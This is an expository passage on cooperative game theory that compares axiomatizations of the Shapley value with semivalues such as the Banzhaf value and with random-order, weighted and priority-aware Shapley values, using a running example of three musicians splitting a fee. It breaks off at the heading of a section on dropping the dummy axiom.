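The most controversial part of Young's route is that each player's payoff depends only on what that player adds to each group. Suppose a venue that liked musicians 1 and 2 as a pair closes, cutting the duo's earnings from $800 to $500 and the trio's from $900 to $600. Musician 3 still adds the same amount to every group. By marginality, musician 3 must still receive $200, while musician 1's Shapley value falls from $400 to $250 and musician 2's from $300 to $150. Musician 3 now earns more than musician 2 and bears none of the loss, although the band's income has fallen by a third.

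One defense of this is that musician 3 had nothing to do with the loss. Basteck and Huettner doubt that a player's payoff should be unaffected by the wider economic environment, especially when the worth of the grand coalition changes dramatically. They therefore propose a weaker condition, constrained marginality, under which a player's payoff must stay the same if both their marginal contributions and v(N) stay the same. In the example, v(N) falls by $300, so the condition allows musician 3's pay to change.

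Basteck and Huettner prove that an efficient value satisfies constrained marginality if and only if it prevents a kind of manipulation in which the members of a coalition raise their combined payoff by shifting worth among their own subgroups, without changing their total worth or what outsiders add. Musician 1's charity contract, which was profitable under the nucleolus but not under the Shapley value, is such a manipulation.

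Constrained marginality, efficiency and symmetry do not single out the Shapley value, because equal division also satisfies them. With three or more players, Basteck and Huettner need two more axioms. The first is the earlier requirement that a coalition's total payoff never rises when only its own worth falls. The second is the null-player axiom, which Young could derive by comparing a null player's game with one in which nobody earns anything. Those two games usually have different values of v(N), in which case constrained marginality does not apply to them.

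## Measures of average impact that need not share out the total

Shapley's and Young's theorems both depend on efficiency, but a booking agent who only wants to know how much difference each musician makes has no money to divide and so doesn't need that axiom. Dubey, Neyman and Weber dropped it in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979) because they wanted to describe a player's prospects in a game rather than divide its proceeds fairly.

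A linear measure that satisfies the dummy axiom must still be a weighted sum of the player's own marginal contributions. If it also satisfies symmetry, the weight on each contribution depends only on the size of the coalition the player joins.

### From seven weights to four

Take any linear measure of musician 1's impact. Linearity means that the measure of a sum of games is the sum of the measures, and that multiplying every worth by a constant multiplies the measure by the same constant. Let a(T) be the number musician 1 gets in the game where coalition T earns $1 and every other coalition earns nothing. Every game is a sum of such games, each multiplied by the worth of its T, so in any game v musician 1 gets

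the sum of a(T) × v(T) over all non-empty coalitions T.

A trio has seven non-empty coalitions, so seven weights determine the measure. So far they can be anything. If the coalition of musicians 2 and 3 had a weight of 1 and every other coalition had a weight of 0, musician 1's measured impact would be what the other two earn as a duo.

The null-player axiom excludes this. Suppose musician 2 earns $1 alone, musicians 1 and 2 earn $1 together, and no other coalition earns anything. Musician 1 changes no coalition's worth by joining it, so musician 1 is null and must get 0. Musician 1's measure in this game is a({2}) + a({1,2}), so the two weights must be negatives of each other. The same argument works for any player i and any non-empty coalition S without i, using the game in which S and S ∪ {i} are worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0.

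Write p(S) for the weight on S with i, so that the weight on S is −p(S). The two terms combine into one, p(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)]. The coalition of i alone pairs up with the empty coalition, which is worth 0. The whole measure is therefore

the sum of p(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)] over all coalitions S without i.

Only marginal contributions remain, with four weights instead of seven.

Voting games need a different argument because the game in the proof is not an ordinary voting game. Musician 2's dollar is lost if musician 3 joins, whereas extra support in a vote normally does no harm. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, avoids this problem by using unanimity games. Suppose every player except i is needed to win. Only the coalition of everyone except i and the grand coalition then win. Player i is null, so the weights on those two coalitions must cancel. Next, suppose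 one of the other players is no longer needed. Four coalitions now win, and the weights on two of them already cancel, so the weights on the other two must cancel as well. Working down to smaller coalitions gives the same result as before. Linearity is also unavailable in voting games, but the transfer axiom can replace it because it too makes the measure a weighted tally of winning and losing coalitions.

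### Weights that behave like probabilities

The dummy axiom also requires the weights to sum to 1. In the game where every coalition containing i earns 1 and every other coalition earns nothing, player i is a dummy who adds 1 to every coalition. The measure therefore equals the sum of the weights, and the axiom requires it to be 1. Choosing three of musician 1's four weights therefore determines the fourth.

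Some of the weights could still be negative. For example, musician 1's weights could be −1 for joining nobody, 1 for joining musician 2, 1 for joining musician 3 and 0 for joining both. If musician 1 earned $100 alone but added nothing when joining others, their impact would be −$100. An axiom called positivity, or monotonicity, rules this out by requiring that nobody get a negative number in a game where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth.

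This condition makes every weight non-negative. For any coalition S without i, there is a game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of S and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. Extra players never do harm in this game, so i's measure cannot be negative. That measure equals p(S), because player i adds 1 to S and nothing to any other coalition.

This completes Weber's theorem, which states that a linear measure satisfies the dummy axiom and positivity if and only if it averages marginal contributions with non-negative weights that sum to 1. These measures are called probabilistic values. The converse holds because an average of contributions that all equal v(i) is v(i), and an average of non-negative contributions is non-negative.

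Weber reads p(S) as player i's subjective probability of joining S. Suppose musician 1 expects musician 2 to turn up with probability 0.9 and musician 3 with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Musician 1's four marginal contributions are 0, 800, 600 and 500, with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45. Their weighted average is $615. *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* studies measures of this kind, in which each player has their own probability of taking part. Musician 1's own probability doesn't affect musician 1's measure, because the measure assumes that musician 1 joins.

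The theorem does not require the players' beliefs to agree. Musician 2 may think musician 3 never turns up, and the resulting measure still satisfies the axioms.

### One weight for each size

An agent who knows only the musicians' fees has no reason to think musician 2 more likely to be present than musician 3. Anonymity requires the weights to reflect this. Swapping the names of musicians 2 and 3 must leave musician 1's measure unchanged, so p({2}) = p({3}). Swapping musician 1 with either of the others shows that all three musicians must have the same weights. In general, p(S) can depend only on the number of players in S, so we can write it as p_s, where s is that number. The symmetry axiom would give the same result because, by Malawski's theorem, the two axioms are equivalent for additive values that satisfy the null-player axiom.

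Probabilistic values whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition a player joins are called semivalues. For three players, let p_k be the weight on each coalition of k other players. The weights must satisfy p_0 + 2p_1 + p_2 = 1, because there are two ways to join exactly one other player, so any two of the weights determine the third.

| Conditions on one player's measure | Three players | Ten players | n players |
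|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 7 | 1,023 | 2^n − 1 |
| Linearity and the null-player axiom | 4 | 512 | 2^(n−1) |
| Linearity and the dummy axiom | 3 | 511 | 2^(n−1) − 1 |
| The same with anonymity | 2 | 9 | n − 1 |
| The same with anonymity and efficiency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Positivity does not appear in the table because it limits the range of the free numbers without reducing how many there are.

With ten players, anonymity reduces the count from 511 to nine. It had no effect in the musicians' game when the measure could treat each game separately, but linearity carries its effects into that game from simpler ones.

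In the musicians' game, musician 1 adds an average of $700 when joining one other musician and $500 when joining both. The corresponding averages are $600 and $300 for musician 2, and $500 and $100 for musician 3. A musician who joins nobody adds nothing. Every semivalue of the game gives each musician a weighted average of their own three figures.

| Measure | Weight on joining nobody | One other | Both others | Musicians 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
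|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 400, 300, 200 | 900 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 475, 375, 275 | 1,125 |
| Contribution to one other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 700, 600, 500 | 1,800 |
| Contribution to both others | 0 | 0 | 1 | 500, 300, 100 | 900 |

The Shapley value gives each size of coalition the same total weight, whereas the Banzhaf value gives each individual coalition the same weight. A musician can join one other musician in two ways, but can join nobody or both others in only one way each, so the Banzhaf value gives duos more weight than the Shapley value does.

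### Efficiency determines the remaining weights

The contributions in the last row add up to $900 only by coincidence. Efficiency must hold in every game, which gives enough equations to determine all the weights.

Add up the measures of all n players and collect the terms that contain v(S), for a coalition S of s players that is not the grand coalition. Each of the s members adds p_{s−1} × v(S), because S is what that member creates by joining the other s − 1. Each of the n − s outsiders subtracts p_s × v(S), because S is what that outsider finds on arrival. For the total to equal v(N) in every game, these terms must cancel:

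s × p_{s−1} = (n − s) × p_s, for every s from 1 to n − 1.

The grand coalition has no outsiders, so its term gives n × p_{n−1} = 1.

For the musicians, the equations are 3p_2 = 1, 2p_1 = p_2 and p_0 = 2p_1. They give weights of 1/3 for joining both others, 1/6 for joining either of them alone and 1/3 for joining nobody. With n players, we start from p_{n−1} = 1/n and work down one size at a time, which gives

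p_s = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!.

These are the Shapley weights from the formula for random orders of arrival, although the derivation never mentions an order.

This is a second proof that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and linearity. It doesn't need to assume positivity or the full dummy axiom, because the weights turn out to be positive and sum to 1. Shapley's proof, which builds games from safes, is slightly stronger because it uses only additivity rather than linearity. But the equations in this proof show that efficiency determines only the weights in the formula, since the marginal contributions appear without it. Without anonymity, the cancellation equations also allow averages in which some orders are more likely than others.

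### The Banzhaf value

Musician 1's Banzhaf value of $475 is the average amount that musician 1 would add if separate fair coin tosses determined whether each of the other two turned up. The three musicians' values total $1,125, which is correct for a measure of average impact but would be a mistake if the values were used to pay the musicians from the $900 fee.

John Banzhaf introduced the measure for voting in 1965. There, it is the probability that a voter's support decides the result when everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. Luxembourg's Banzhaf value is therefore 1/32 under both the Council's four-member rule and unanimity, although its Shapley values differ by a factor of ten.

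Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance*, derive the Banzhaf value from the dummy axiom and one other condition, without assuming linearity or anonymity. The other condition is that a player's payoff must not change when worth moves between two coalitions that both contain the player.

The proof turns the player into a dummy. Musician 1 adds $0, $800, $600 and $500 to the four possible coalitions of the others, an average of $475. We raise musician 1's solo worth from $0 to $475, and lower the worth of musicians 1 and 2 from $800 to $475, musicians 1 and 3 from $600 to $475, and the trio from $900 to $875. The changes of +475, −325, −125 and −25 add up to zero, so they only move worth between coalitions that include musician 1. Musician 1 now adds $475 to every coalition, so by the dummy axiom musician 1 gets $475 in the new game,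 and must have got $475 in the old one.

The null-player axiom would not be enough, because musician 1 becomes a dummy with a positive worth. The transfer condition is reasonable for a measure that treats all coalitions as equally likely. It makes less sense for a payment, since musician 1's pay would stay the same if $100 moved from the trio's fee to a duo that never performs.

### Dividing by the total

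Many people normalise the Banzhaf figures by dividing each by the total, which gives the Banzhaf index used for the shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes. This practice mattered in American courts, which were judging whether weighted voting in local legislatures gave districts equal representation. According to Weber, the courts were willing to accept a system if each legislator's relative power was roughly proportional to the district's population.

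Weber objects that the total combines different people's subjective probabilities, which is like "adding apples and oranges". In Weber's example, three large shareholders have 40, 30 and 20 votes, a great many small shareholders divide the remaining ten equally, and a motion needs 55 votes to pass. If the shareholders with 30 and 20 votes support a motion and the largest opposes it, they need half of the small shareholders' votes, which is about what they would get if each small shareholder tossed a coin. Each small shareholder has only a small chance of being decisive, but the sum of these chances grows without limit as the number of small shareholders grows. Normalisation therefore leaves the three large shareholders with almost no power.

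Now suppose the largest shareholder gives a tiny fraction of a vote to the small ones. Half of the small shareholders' votes is then slightly more than the other two need, so with enough small shareholders the motion almost certainly passes. The small shareholders are almost never decisive, and the normalised figures jump to one third for each large shareholder, so the largest appears to have gained a third of all the power by giving votes away.

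Weber concludes that only the Shapley–Shubik index is suitable for weighted voting. The example is a much stronger objection to normalising the Banzhaf value than to the value itself. With a very large number of small shareholders, the large ones have raw values close to 5/8, 3/8 and 3/8 before the gift and 1/2 each after it, so the largest loses power by giving votes away, as one would expect. If all the voters toss coins, the total also has a clear meaning, as the expected number of decisive voters. Several voters can be decisive at once. For example, when three people vote by majority and split two to one, both members of the majority are decisive.

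### Players who join with a random probability

A semivalue for three-player games does not determine one for four-player games. An agent who represents bands of every size needs a measure for each size, and these measures should be consistent. In particular, counting a roadie who never affects the fee as a fourth player should not change the three musicians' figures.

Let q_0, q_1, q_2 and q_3 be the weights for four players. When a musician joins s other musicians, the roadie may be present or absent, and these cases have weights q_{s+1} and q_s, so consistency requires p_s = q_s + q_{s+1}. Some three-player semivalues cannot meet this condition. The measure that counts only joining exactly one other player has p_0 = 0, p_1 = 1/2 and p_2 = 0. Then q_0 + q_1 = 0 and q_2 + q_3 = 0. Since the weights are non-negative, all four must be zero, which contradicts q_1 + q_2 = 1/2.

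Dubey and colleagues found all the semivalues that work for every finite set of players. There is exactly one for each probability distribution ξ on the numbers from 0 to 1, and its weights are

p_s = ∫ t^s (1 − t)^(n − s − 1) dξ(t), with t running from 0 to 1.

The formula describes a two-stage experiment. The first stage draws a number t from the distribution ξ. In the second, each of the other players joins independently with probability t. For a given t, the chance that exactly the s members of S join is t^s (1 − t)^(n − s − 1), since the other n − s − 1 players must stay out. The integral averages this chance over t. The semivalue is the amount player i can expect to add to the players who have joined.

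If t is always 1/2, everyone tosses a fair coin and the result is the Banzhaf value. If t is always 1, player i joins everybody else, and the measure for musician 3 is $100. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the integral equals s!(n − s − 1)!/n! and the result is the Shapley value.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values therefore differ in how much they assume people's decisions have in common. When t is uncertain, decisions tend to match, because a high t makes everyone likely to join and a low t makes everyone likely to stay away. Under unanimity, Luxembourg is decisive if all five other countries agree. This happens one time in 32 if each country independently has an even chance of agreeing, but one time in six if they share a probability of agreeing that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The Shapley value is the better estimate for governments that respond to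 the same arguments, and the Banzhaf value is better for governments whose views are unrelated and evenly balanced.

One of the two proofs by Dubey and colleagues explains why a shared probability appears. From player i's position, each other player is either present or absent, and by anonymity the probability of any pattern depends only on how many are present. De Finetti's theorem shows that an endless sequence of this kind must behave like tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn at random. The measure that counts only the effect of joining exactly one other player does not behave this way, because musician 2's presence guarantees musician 3's absence, which is possible only when the supply of interchangeable players is limited.

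Semivalues can also be described using arrival times. Player i's arrival time within an hour has the distribution ξ, while everyone else is equally likely to arrive at any moment. Under the Banzhaf value, each player expects to arrive exactly halfway through the hour and expects the others to arrive at any time. Weber calls this "highly idiosyncratic" and points out that the Shapley value is the only semivalue for which all the players' expectations are consistent. His criticism is fair if players really do arrive in some order, but it doesn't apply to a vote by independent coin tosses, where one set of probabilities describes all the players' votes.

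The same model shows how far a measure's total can differ from v(N). In a majority vote among nine people, the Banzhaf values add up to about 2.46, and with 99 people they add up to about 8. If nine people must agree unanimously, the total is only 0.035. Dubey and colleagues' results imply a limit for semivalues whose distribution is less concentrated. For example, if the density of ξ never exceeds twice the uniform density, each player's measure is at most twice their Shapley value in any game where extra players do no harm, so the total is at most twice v(N). The Banzhaf value has no such limit because its distribution puts all its probability on a single point.

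Researchers now use both families to value data. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* describes applications in which the players are training examples and a coalition's worth is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in that coalition. In other applications it describes, the players are the inputs a model uses to make a prediction.

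### The utility of playing a role

Roth treats the value as a utility, which turns each axiom into a statement about one person's preferences.

van den Brink and Rusinowska (2017), in *The Degree Measure as Utility Function over Positions in Networks*, explain the method. It starts with a person who can compare positions in games, such as being musician 1 in the trio or holding one of the keys to a safe. The person can also compare lotteries over positions, such as a coin toss between those two. If the preferences are consistent and vary smoothly with the probabilities, a utility function represents them, and the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. We can set them by giving a null player's position a utility of 0 and the only key to a safe holding a dollar a utility of 1.

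Anonymity then means the person doesn't care which name goes with a role. The null-player axiom means a role that can never add anything is no better or worse to them than a role in a game where nobody can earn anything. Linearity comes from the person being neutral to ordinary risk, which means they are indifferent between a coin toss over two games and the average of those games. The musicians' figures of 400, 300 and 200 are one person's valuations of three roles, not the utilities of three different people.

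The efficiency axiom here takes the form of neutrality to strategic risk. If r keys are all needed to unlock a dollar, someone neutral to this risk values holding one key at 1/r of a dollar, so the r positions together are worth exactly a dollar. For someone averse to the risk, the positions can consistently add up to less than a dollar.

These valuations of keys determine all the others because every game is a sum of safes. A person who is neutral to ordinary risk therefore only has to say what one of two keys is worth, one of three, and so on. Under a semivalue with distribution ξ, one of r keys is worth the average of t^(r − 1), the chance that the other r − 1 key-holders have already joined. For two, three and four keys, the Shapley value gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the Banzhaf value gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The Banzhaf figures are never higher than the Shapley figures, and van den Brink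 and Rusinowska report Roth's result that the Banzhaf figures represent an aversion to strategic risk.

The description "averse" is misleading for the musicians. Each of their roles is worth $75 more under the Banzhaf value than under the Shapley value, although an averse person ought to rate risky roles lower. The difference comes from the trio's dividend of −$900, of which each musician bears a third ($300) under the Shapley value but only a quarter ($225) under the Banzhaf value. Because of linearity, a person who gives too little weight to a share in a gain must also give too little weight, by the same proportion, to a share in a loss. A cautious person would usually give the loss extra weight, so the term "averse" fits safes with money in them better than games in general.

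In games where only pairs produce anything, a single number describes a person's whole attitude to strategic risk. In *Degree centrality, von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility and externalities in networks*, van den Brink and Rusinowska (2024) prove, under some regularity conditions, that a person who is neutral to ordinary risk values a role in such a game in proportion to the total worth of the player's pairs. If the trio earns $1,800, the sum of the three duos' fees, those totals are $1,400, $1,200 and $1,000. A person who values one of two keys at 50 cents rates the roles at $700, $600 and $500, which are the Shapley values. Someone who values the key at 40 cents rates them at $560, $480 and $400, in the same order. Van den Brink and Rusinowska also allow a role's appeal to depend on how the other players are connected, and extend the method to general games. This gives a wider class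 of values that includes the Shapley value.

*Power Indices and the Veil of Ignorance* applies Roth's approach to people who must judge voting rules before they know which role they will have. If you are equally likely to get any of three roles, efficiency makes your expected value 1/3 under every rule, including a dictatorship, because the three values always add up to 1. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore gives you no reason to prefer one rule to another. Your expected Banzhaf value is 1/2 under majority rule, 1/3 under a dictatorship and 1/4 under unanimity, so you would choose majority rule. Efficiency is hard to defend for someone choosing a constitution to maximize their influence.

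A utility combines a role's risk and average return in one number. Kargin (2005), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, reports the risk separately as the standard deviation of a player's marginal contribution over random orders of arrival. This standard deviation is zero for a dummy, who adds the same amount in every order, and equal for symmetric players. In the table of six orders, it is $300 for musician 1, about $271 for musician 2 and about $224 for musician 3. Musician 3 has the smallest risk in dollars but the largest relative to Shapley value, which is $200 for musician 3.

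## Dropping symmetry: fixed orders and unequal weights

A value can satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom and still favour some players over others. The simplest value of this kind fixes one order of arrival and pays each player their marginal contribution in that order. For the musicians, the order 1, 2, 3 gives payoffs of $0, $800 and $100. This rule can make sense when the players actually arrive in a particular order. For example, if towns join a water main in different years, each could pay for the extra pipe it needed.

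When a safe needs two keys, the key-holder who arrives second gets the whole dollar inside, but arriving later isn't always better. Musician 3 gets $100 by arriving last in the order 1, 2, 3, and $600 by arriving second in the order 1, 3, 2.

### Averages over orders

Averages of fixed-order payoffs also satisfy the three axioms, and so do some combinations that subtract payoffs. If we add the payoffs for the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 and subtract those for 2, 1, 3, the musicians get −$300, $1,200 and $0. The total is still $900, and this rule is linear and gives null players nothing in every game. But musician 1 has to pay $300 to join, even though the band's fee never falls when somebody joins.

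Monotonicity excludes such rules because it requires that no player get a negative payoff in a game where adding players to a coalition never lowers its worth. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, proved that the values satisfying monotonicity and the other three axioms are exactly the random-order values. A random-order value gives each player the average of their marginal contributions over the possible orders of the players, weighted by any probability distribution over those orders.

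The proof starts from the previous section's weighted sums of marginal contributions, and monotonicity makes the weights non-negative. As before, efficiency requires that for every coalition S other than the empty and grand coalitions, the weights on contributions that complete S have the same total as the weights on contributions that enlarge it. We can then imagine a group that forms one player at a time. Once it consists of S, each outsider joins next with a probability proportional to their weight for joining S. Because the totals match at every such coalition, the overall chance that the group reaches S and player i joins next equals i's weight for joining S, so i's payoff is an expected marginal contribution.

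Random-order values can give musician 3 anything from $0 to $600. If the order is 2, 1, 3 with probability 5/8 and 1, 2, 3 with probability 3/8, the payoffs are $500, $300 and $100, the only allocation in the core. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) reports Weber's result that random orders can produce every core allocation. However, an outsider using such a rule has to choose a probability for every order, and ten players can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

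### Dividing each dividend by weight

Shapley proposed a much smaller family in his 1953 doctoral thesis. In a weighted Shapley value, each player has a fixed positive weight, and the members of each coalition divide its dividend in proportion to their weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so nine numbers are enough to describe the weights of ten players. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the musicians' payoffs are:

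| Coalition | Dividend | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 800 | 533.3 | 266.7 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 and 3 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| All three | −900 | −450 | −225 | −225 |
| Total | 900 | 483.3 | 241.7 | 175 |

These are also random-order payoffs. We build the order from the end, choosing the last musician with probability proportional to weight, then the second-last in the same way from those who remain. Musician 1 comes last half the time, and musicians 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. A player with a larger weight therefore tends to arrive later, and in the safe example the last key-holder to arrive gets the money.

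*On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) also allows weights of zero. A player with zero weight gets nothing from a safe if someone with a positive weight holds another key. If all the key-holders have zero weight, a second set of weights applies to them, and so on. In the extreme case, no two players rank equally, and the result is a fixed-order rule.

Kalai and Samet's partnership axiom distinguishes weighted Shapley values from other random-order values. A coalition is a partnership if no proper subset of it adds anything to any group of outsiders. The axiom requires partners to divide their combined payoff as they would in a game where they receive that amount only if all of them cooperate.

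Suppose a rule gives equal weight to the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. In a two-key safe, players 1 and 2 get half each. In a three-key safe, player 1 gets half and player 2 gets nothing, because player 2 never comes last. Players 1 and 2 are partners in the three-key safe, so the partnership axiom requires a quarter each. Kalai and Samet prove that a value satisfies this axiom, efficiency, additivity, monotonicity and the null-player axiom if and only if it is a weighted Shapley value, with zero weights allowed.

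### Players who stand for groups

Kalai and Samet use weights mainly because a player may represent many people, as a political party or a city does. Suppose musician 1 is a pair of singers who perform only together. The band then has four members, and the ordinary Shapley value gives each singer about $241.70, or $483.30 for the pair. Musician 1 gets the same amount with weights of 2, 1 and 1. Kalai and Samet prove that weighting each group by its size always gives it the sum of its members' ordinary Shapley values, provided each group can take part only if all its members do.

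If instead either singer could perform the part alone, the four-person Shapley value would give the pair about $317, less than the $400 that a single musician 1 would get, because each singer can replace the other. Musicians 2 and 3 would get about $358 and $225. Group size can therefore justify a larger or a smaller share, depending on whether the group needs all its members. A city can usually act without every resident's consent, so its population alone is a weak reason to give it a larger weight.

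The singers who can replace each other belong to what Kalai and Samet call a coalition of representatives, in which any one member contributes as much as all of them together. A second axiom requires representatives to divide their payoff as they would divide the contents of a safe that any one of them could open. Unequal weights violate this axiom. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, for example, players 1 and 2 divide the contents in the ratio 1 to 2 if they alone have keys, but 2 to 5 if player 3 also has one.

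With at least three players, the Shapley value is the only value that satisfies both this axiom and the partnership axiom, along with efficiency, additivity, the null-player axiom and a slightly stronger form of monotonicity. Because this result doesn't assume symmetry, it is a good argument for equal weights, but only for someone who wants both axioms. Kalai and Samet recommend the partnership axiom for sharing revenue and the other axiom for sharing costs, and each by itself allows unequal weights.

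### Where do the weights come from?

Unequal weights can reflect differences between players that may matter but that v leaves out. Kalai and Samet mention two players who can earn a profit only together, but one has to put in more effort. They also mention bargaining ability, patience and past experience.

But the axioms don't determine the weights, as Kalai and Samet acknowledge, and a plausible reason for unequal pay may not justify any particular weights. If one of two partners has to work harder, weights of 2 and 1 give that partner $300 more than the other when the project earns $900, but only $3 more when it earns $9, even if the extra work is the same. Subtracting the cost of the work from v would be more accurate. Weights are easier to defend when they represent bargaining ability, since a better bargainer may well win a larger share of whatever is at stake.

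A larger weight can also reduce a player's payoff. Suppose musicians 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1. Musician 3 gets $200 with a weight of 1 and about $217 with a weight of 2, but only about $159 with a weight of 10. As the weight grows, the payoff falls towards $100, because musician 3 gets almost all of the $1,000 in dividends from their two duos but also bears almost all of the trio's −$900 dividend. Dehez calls this "an embarrassing fact" if weights are supposed to measure importance, and reports that it never happens in convex games, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. In other games, an outsider who wants to reward a player has to check that a larger weight would raise that player's payoff.

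Fixed weights also don't respond to changes in the game. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, describe farmers who pool their land and labour. Weights equal to landholdings divide the harvest in proportion to land, but if one farmer buys a field from another, the old weights no longer match their landholdings. Their proportional Shapley value uses each player's solo worth as the weight. The weights then change with the game, and symmetric players receive equal payoffs, but the value isn't linear, and it can't divide the musicians' fee because all three solo worths are zero.

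### Requiring only the same sign

Symmetric players could perhaps receive different amounts, within limits. Sign symmetry requires only that their payoffs be both positive, both negative or both zero. In *Sign symmetry vs symmetry*, Casajus (2018) proved that this condition can replace symmetry both in Young's theorem and alongside efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. In both cases, only the Shapley value remains, even though sign symmetry seems very weak, since by itself it would allow one of two symmetric players to get $899 and the other $1.

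To see why in the second case, suppose a rule pays two symmetric musicians $300 and $200. Then charge each of them $250 for taking part, whoever else plays. Each charge is a separate game in which one musician is a dummy with a worth of −$250, so by linearity their payoffs become $50 and −$50. The musicians are still symmetric, but their payoffs have opposite signs. This works for any difference in pay, because we can always choose a charge between the two payoffs.

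This argument needs the dummy axiom, which here follows from efficiency and the null-player axiom. *Sign Properties and Axiomatizations of the Weighted Division Value* (Li, Xu and van den Brink, 2021) replaces the null-player axiom with the requirement that a nullifying player, who reduces the worth of any coalition they join to zero, receive nothing. Sign symmetry then allows any rule that gives each player a fixed positive share of v(N). Under such a rule, payoffs don't depend on who incurred a charge, so the charge can't make one player's payoff positive and another's negative.

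A still weaker condition does allow weights. Casajus (2019), in *Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values*, applies the sign requirement only to mutually dependent players, meaning symmetric players who each add nothing to a coalition without the other. Two people who each hold one of the two keys needed to open a safe are mutually dependent, but not if each must also pay a separate charge. With efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, this condition gives exactly the weighted Shapley values with positive weights.

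Béal and Navarro (2020), in *Necessary versus equal players in axiomatic studies*, weaken the condition further by applying it only to necessary players, without whom every coalition earns nothing. They show that any two players must still divide their combined share of a safe in the same ratio for every safe, which amounts to giving each player a fixed weight. Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 divide a two-key safe in the ratio 2 to 1, but all three players share a three-key safe equally. If the first safe holds $90 and the second holds a debt of $120, player 1 gets 60 − 40 = $20 and player 2 gets 30 − 40 = −$10. Both players are necessary, so these opposite signs violate the condition.

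The table shows what each condition yields when we add it to efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom.

| Added condition | Values that remain |
|---|---|
| Equal pay for all symmetric players | Shapley value |
| Equal pay for necessary players only | Shapley value |
| Same sign for all symmetric players | Shapley value |
| Same sign for necessary players only | Weighted Shapley values with positive weights |
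| Monotonicity and the partnership axiom | Weighted Shapley values, zero weights allowed |
| Monotonicity | Random-order values |

The second row, also a result of Béal and Navarro, shows that the standard theorem still holds if symmetry requires equal payoffs only for players without whom every coalition earns nothing. This is enough because the proof applies symmetry only to the key-holders of a safe, all of whom are needed to open it.

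### Priorities between players

Machine-learning researchers have recently revived unequal treatment to deal with copying. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* that symmetry pays a copier as much as the original author. Suppose dataset A improves a model by $100, and dataset B is a copy of A, so having both is worth no more than having one. A and B are symmetric, so the Shapley value gives each $50. If A must arrive before B, A gets $100 and B gets nothing.

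Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, combine two kinds of priority. A hard priority requires one player to come before another, which rules out some orders. A soft priority is a weight that makes a player tend to come later, as in the weighted Shapley value. For an order π, let S_t be the first t players and M_t those members of S_t who don't have to come before any other member. The probability of π is proportional to the product, over all positions t, of

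|M_t| × (the weight of the player in position t) / (the total weight of M_t).

The factor |M_t|, the number of players in M_t, ensures that equal weights make all the permitted orders equally likely.

If musician 1 must come before musician 2, three orders remain.

| Order | Probability with equal weights | Probability if musician 3 has double weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
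| 3, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 | 200, 466.7, 233.3 | 100, 550, 250 |

As musician 3's weight grows without limit, only the order 1, 2, 3 remains, and the payoffs are again $0, $800 and $100.

Even with equal weights, coming first cuts musician 1's payoff from the Shapley value of $400 to $200. An early place protects a player whom others could replace but hurts one whom others need. If dataset A were useless until B corrected its errors, putting A first would give B the full $100. A record of who came first is therefore not enough to decide the order, and the method suits copying much better than collaboration.

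These values still satisfy efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and monotonicity because they are random-order values. Lee, Liu and colleagues replace symmetry with a requirement that some key-holders get nothing from certain safes. If everyone who must precede a key-holder also has a key, any key-holder who must come before another gets nothing. Further conditions on the probabilities of the orders, rather than on the payoffs, then single out the formula. These conditions give little reason to think that random orders are a fair way to divide money.

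The generalized version gives each priority a strength instead of enforcing it strictly. An order becomes less likely the more priorities it violates and the stronger they are. Priorities can therefore form a cycle, as when voters prefer the first of three language models to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. For the musicians, suppose all weights are equal and each order that puts musician 2 before musician 1 is half as likely as each of the remaining orders. The payoffs are then about $333, $356 and $211, between the Shapley value and the payoffs under the strict rule.

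Lee, Tang and colleagues applied this version to groups of language models, using people's preferences between pairs of models as priorities. The models' values changed substantially with the balance between pairwise priorities and individual weights. They regard this balance as the evaluator's preference and recommend reporting the values for a range of settings. Reporting a range is reasonable for measuring contributions, but musicians dividing a fee still need somebody to choose one setting and defend it.

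## Dropping the dummy axiom: equal division and solidarity

In the earlier game, only the duo of musicians 1 and 2 and the full trio earn money, $60 in each case, so musician 3 is null. The Shapley value pays musicians 1, 2 and 3 $30, $30 and $0, while equal division pays them $20 each. The solidarity value, which credits each player with part of what their partners add, pays about $23.33, $23.33 and $13.33. All three rules are efficient, linear and symmetric, but only the Shapley value satisfies the null-player axiom. Because the dummy axiom implies the null-player axiom, the other two rules violate both.

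### What the remaining axioms allow

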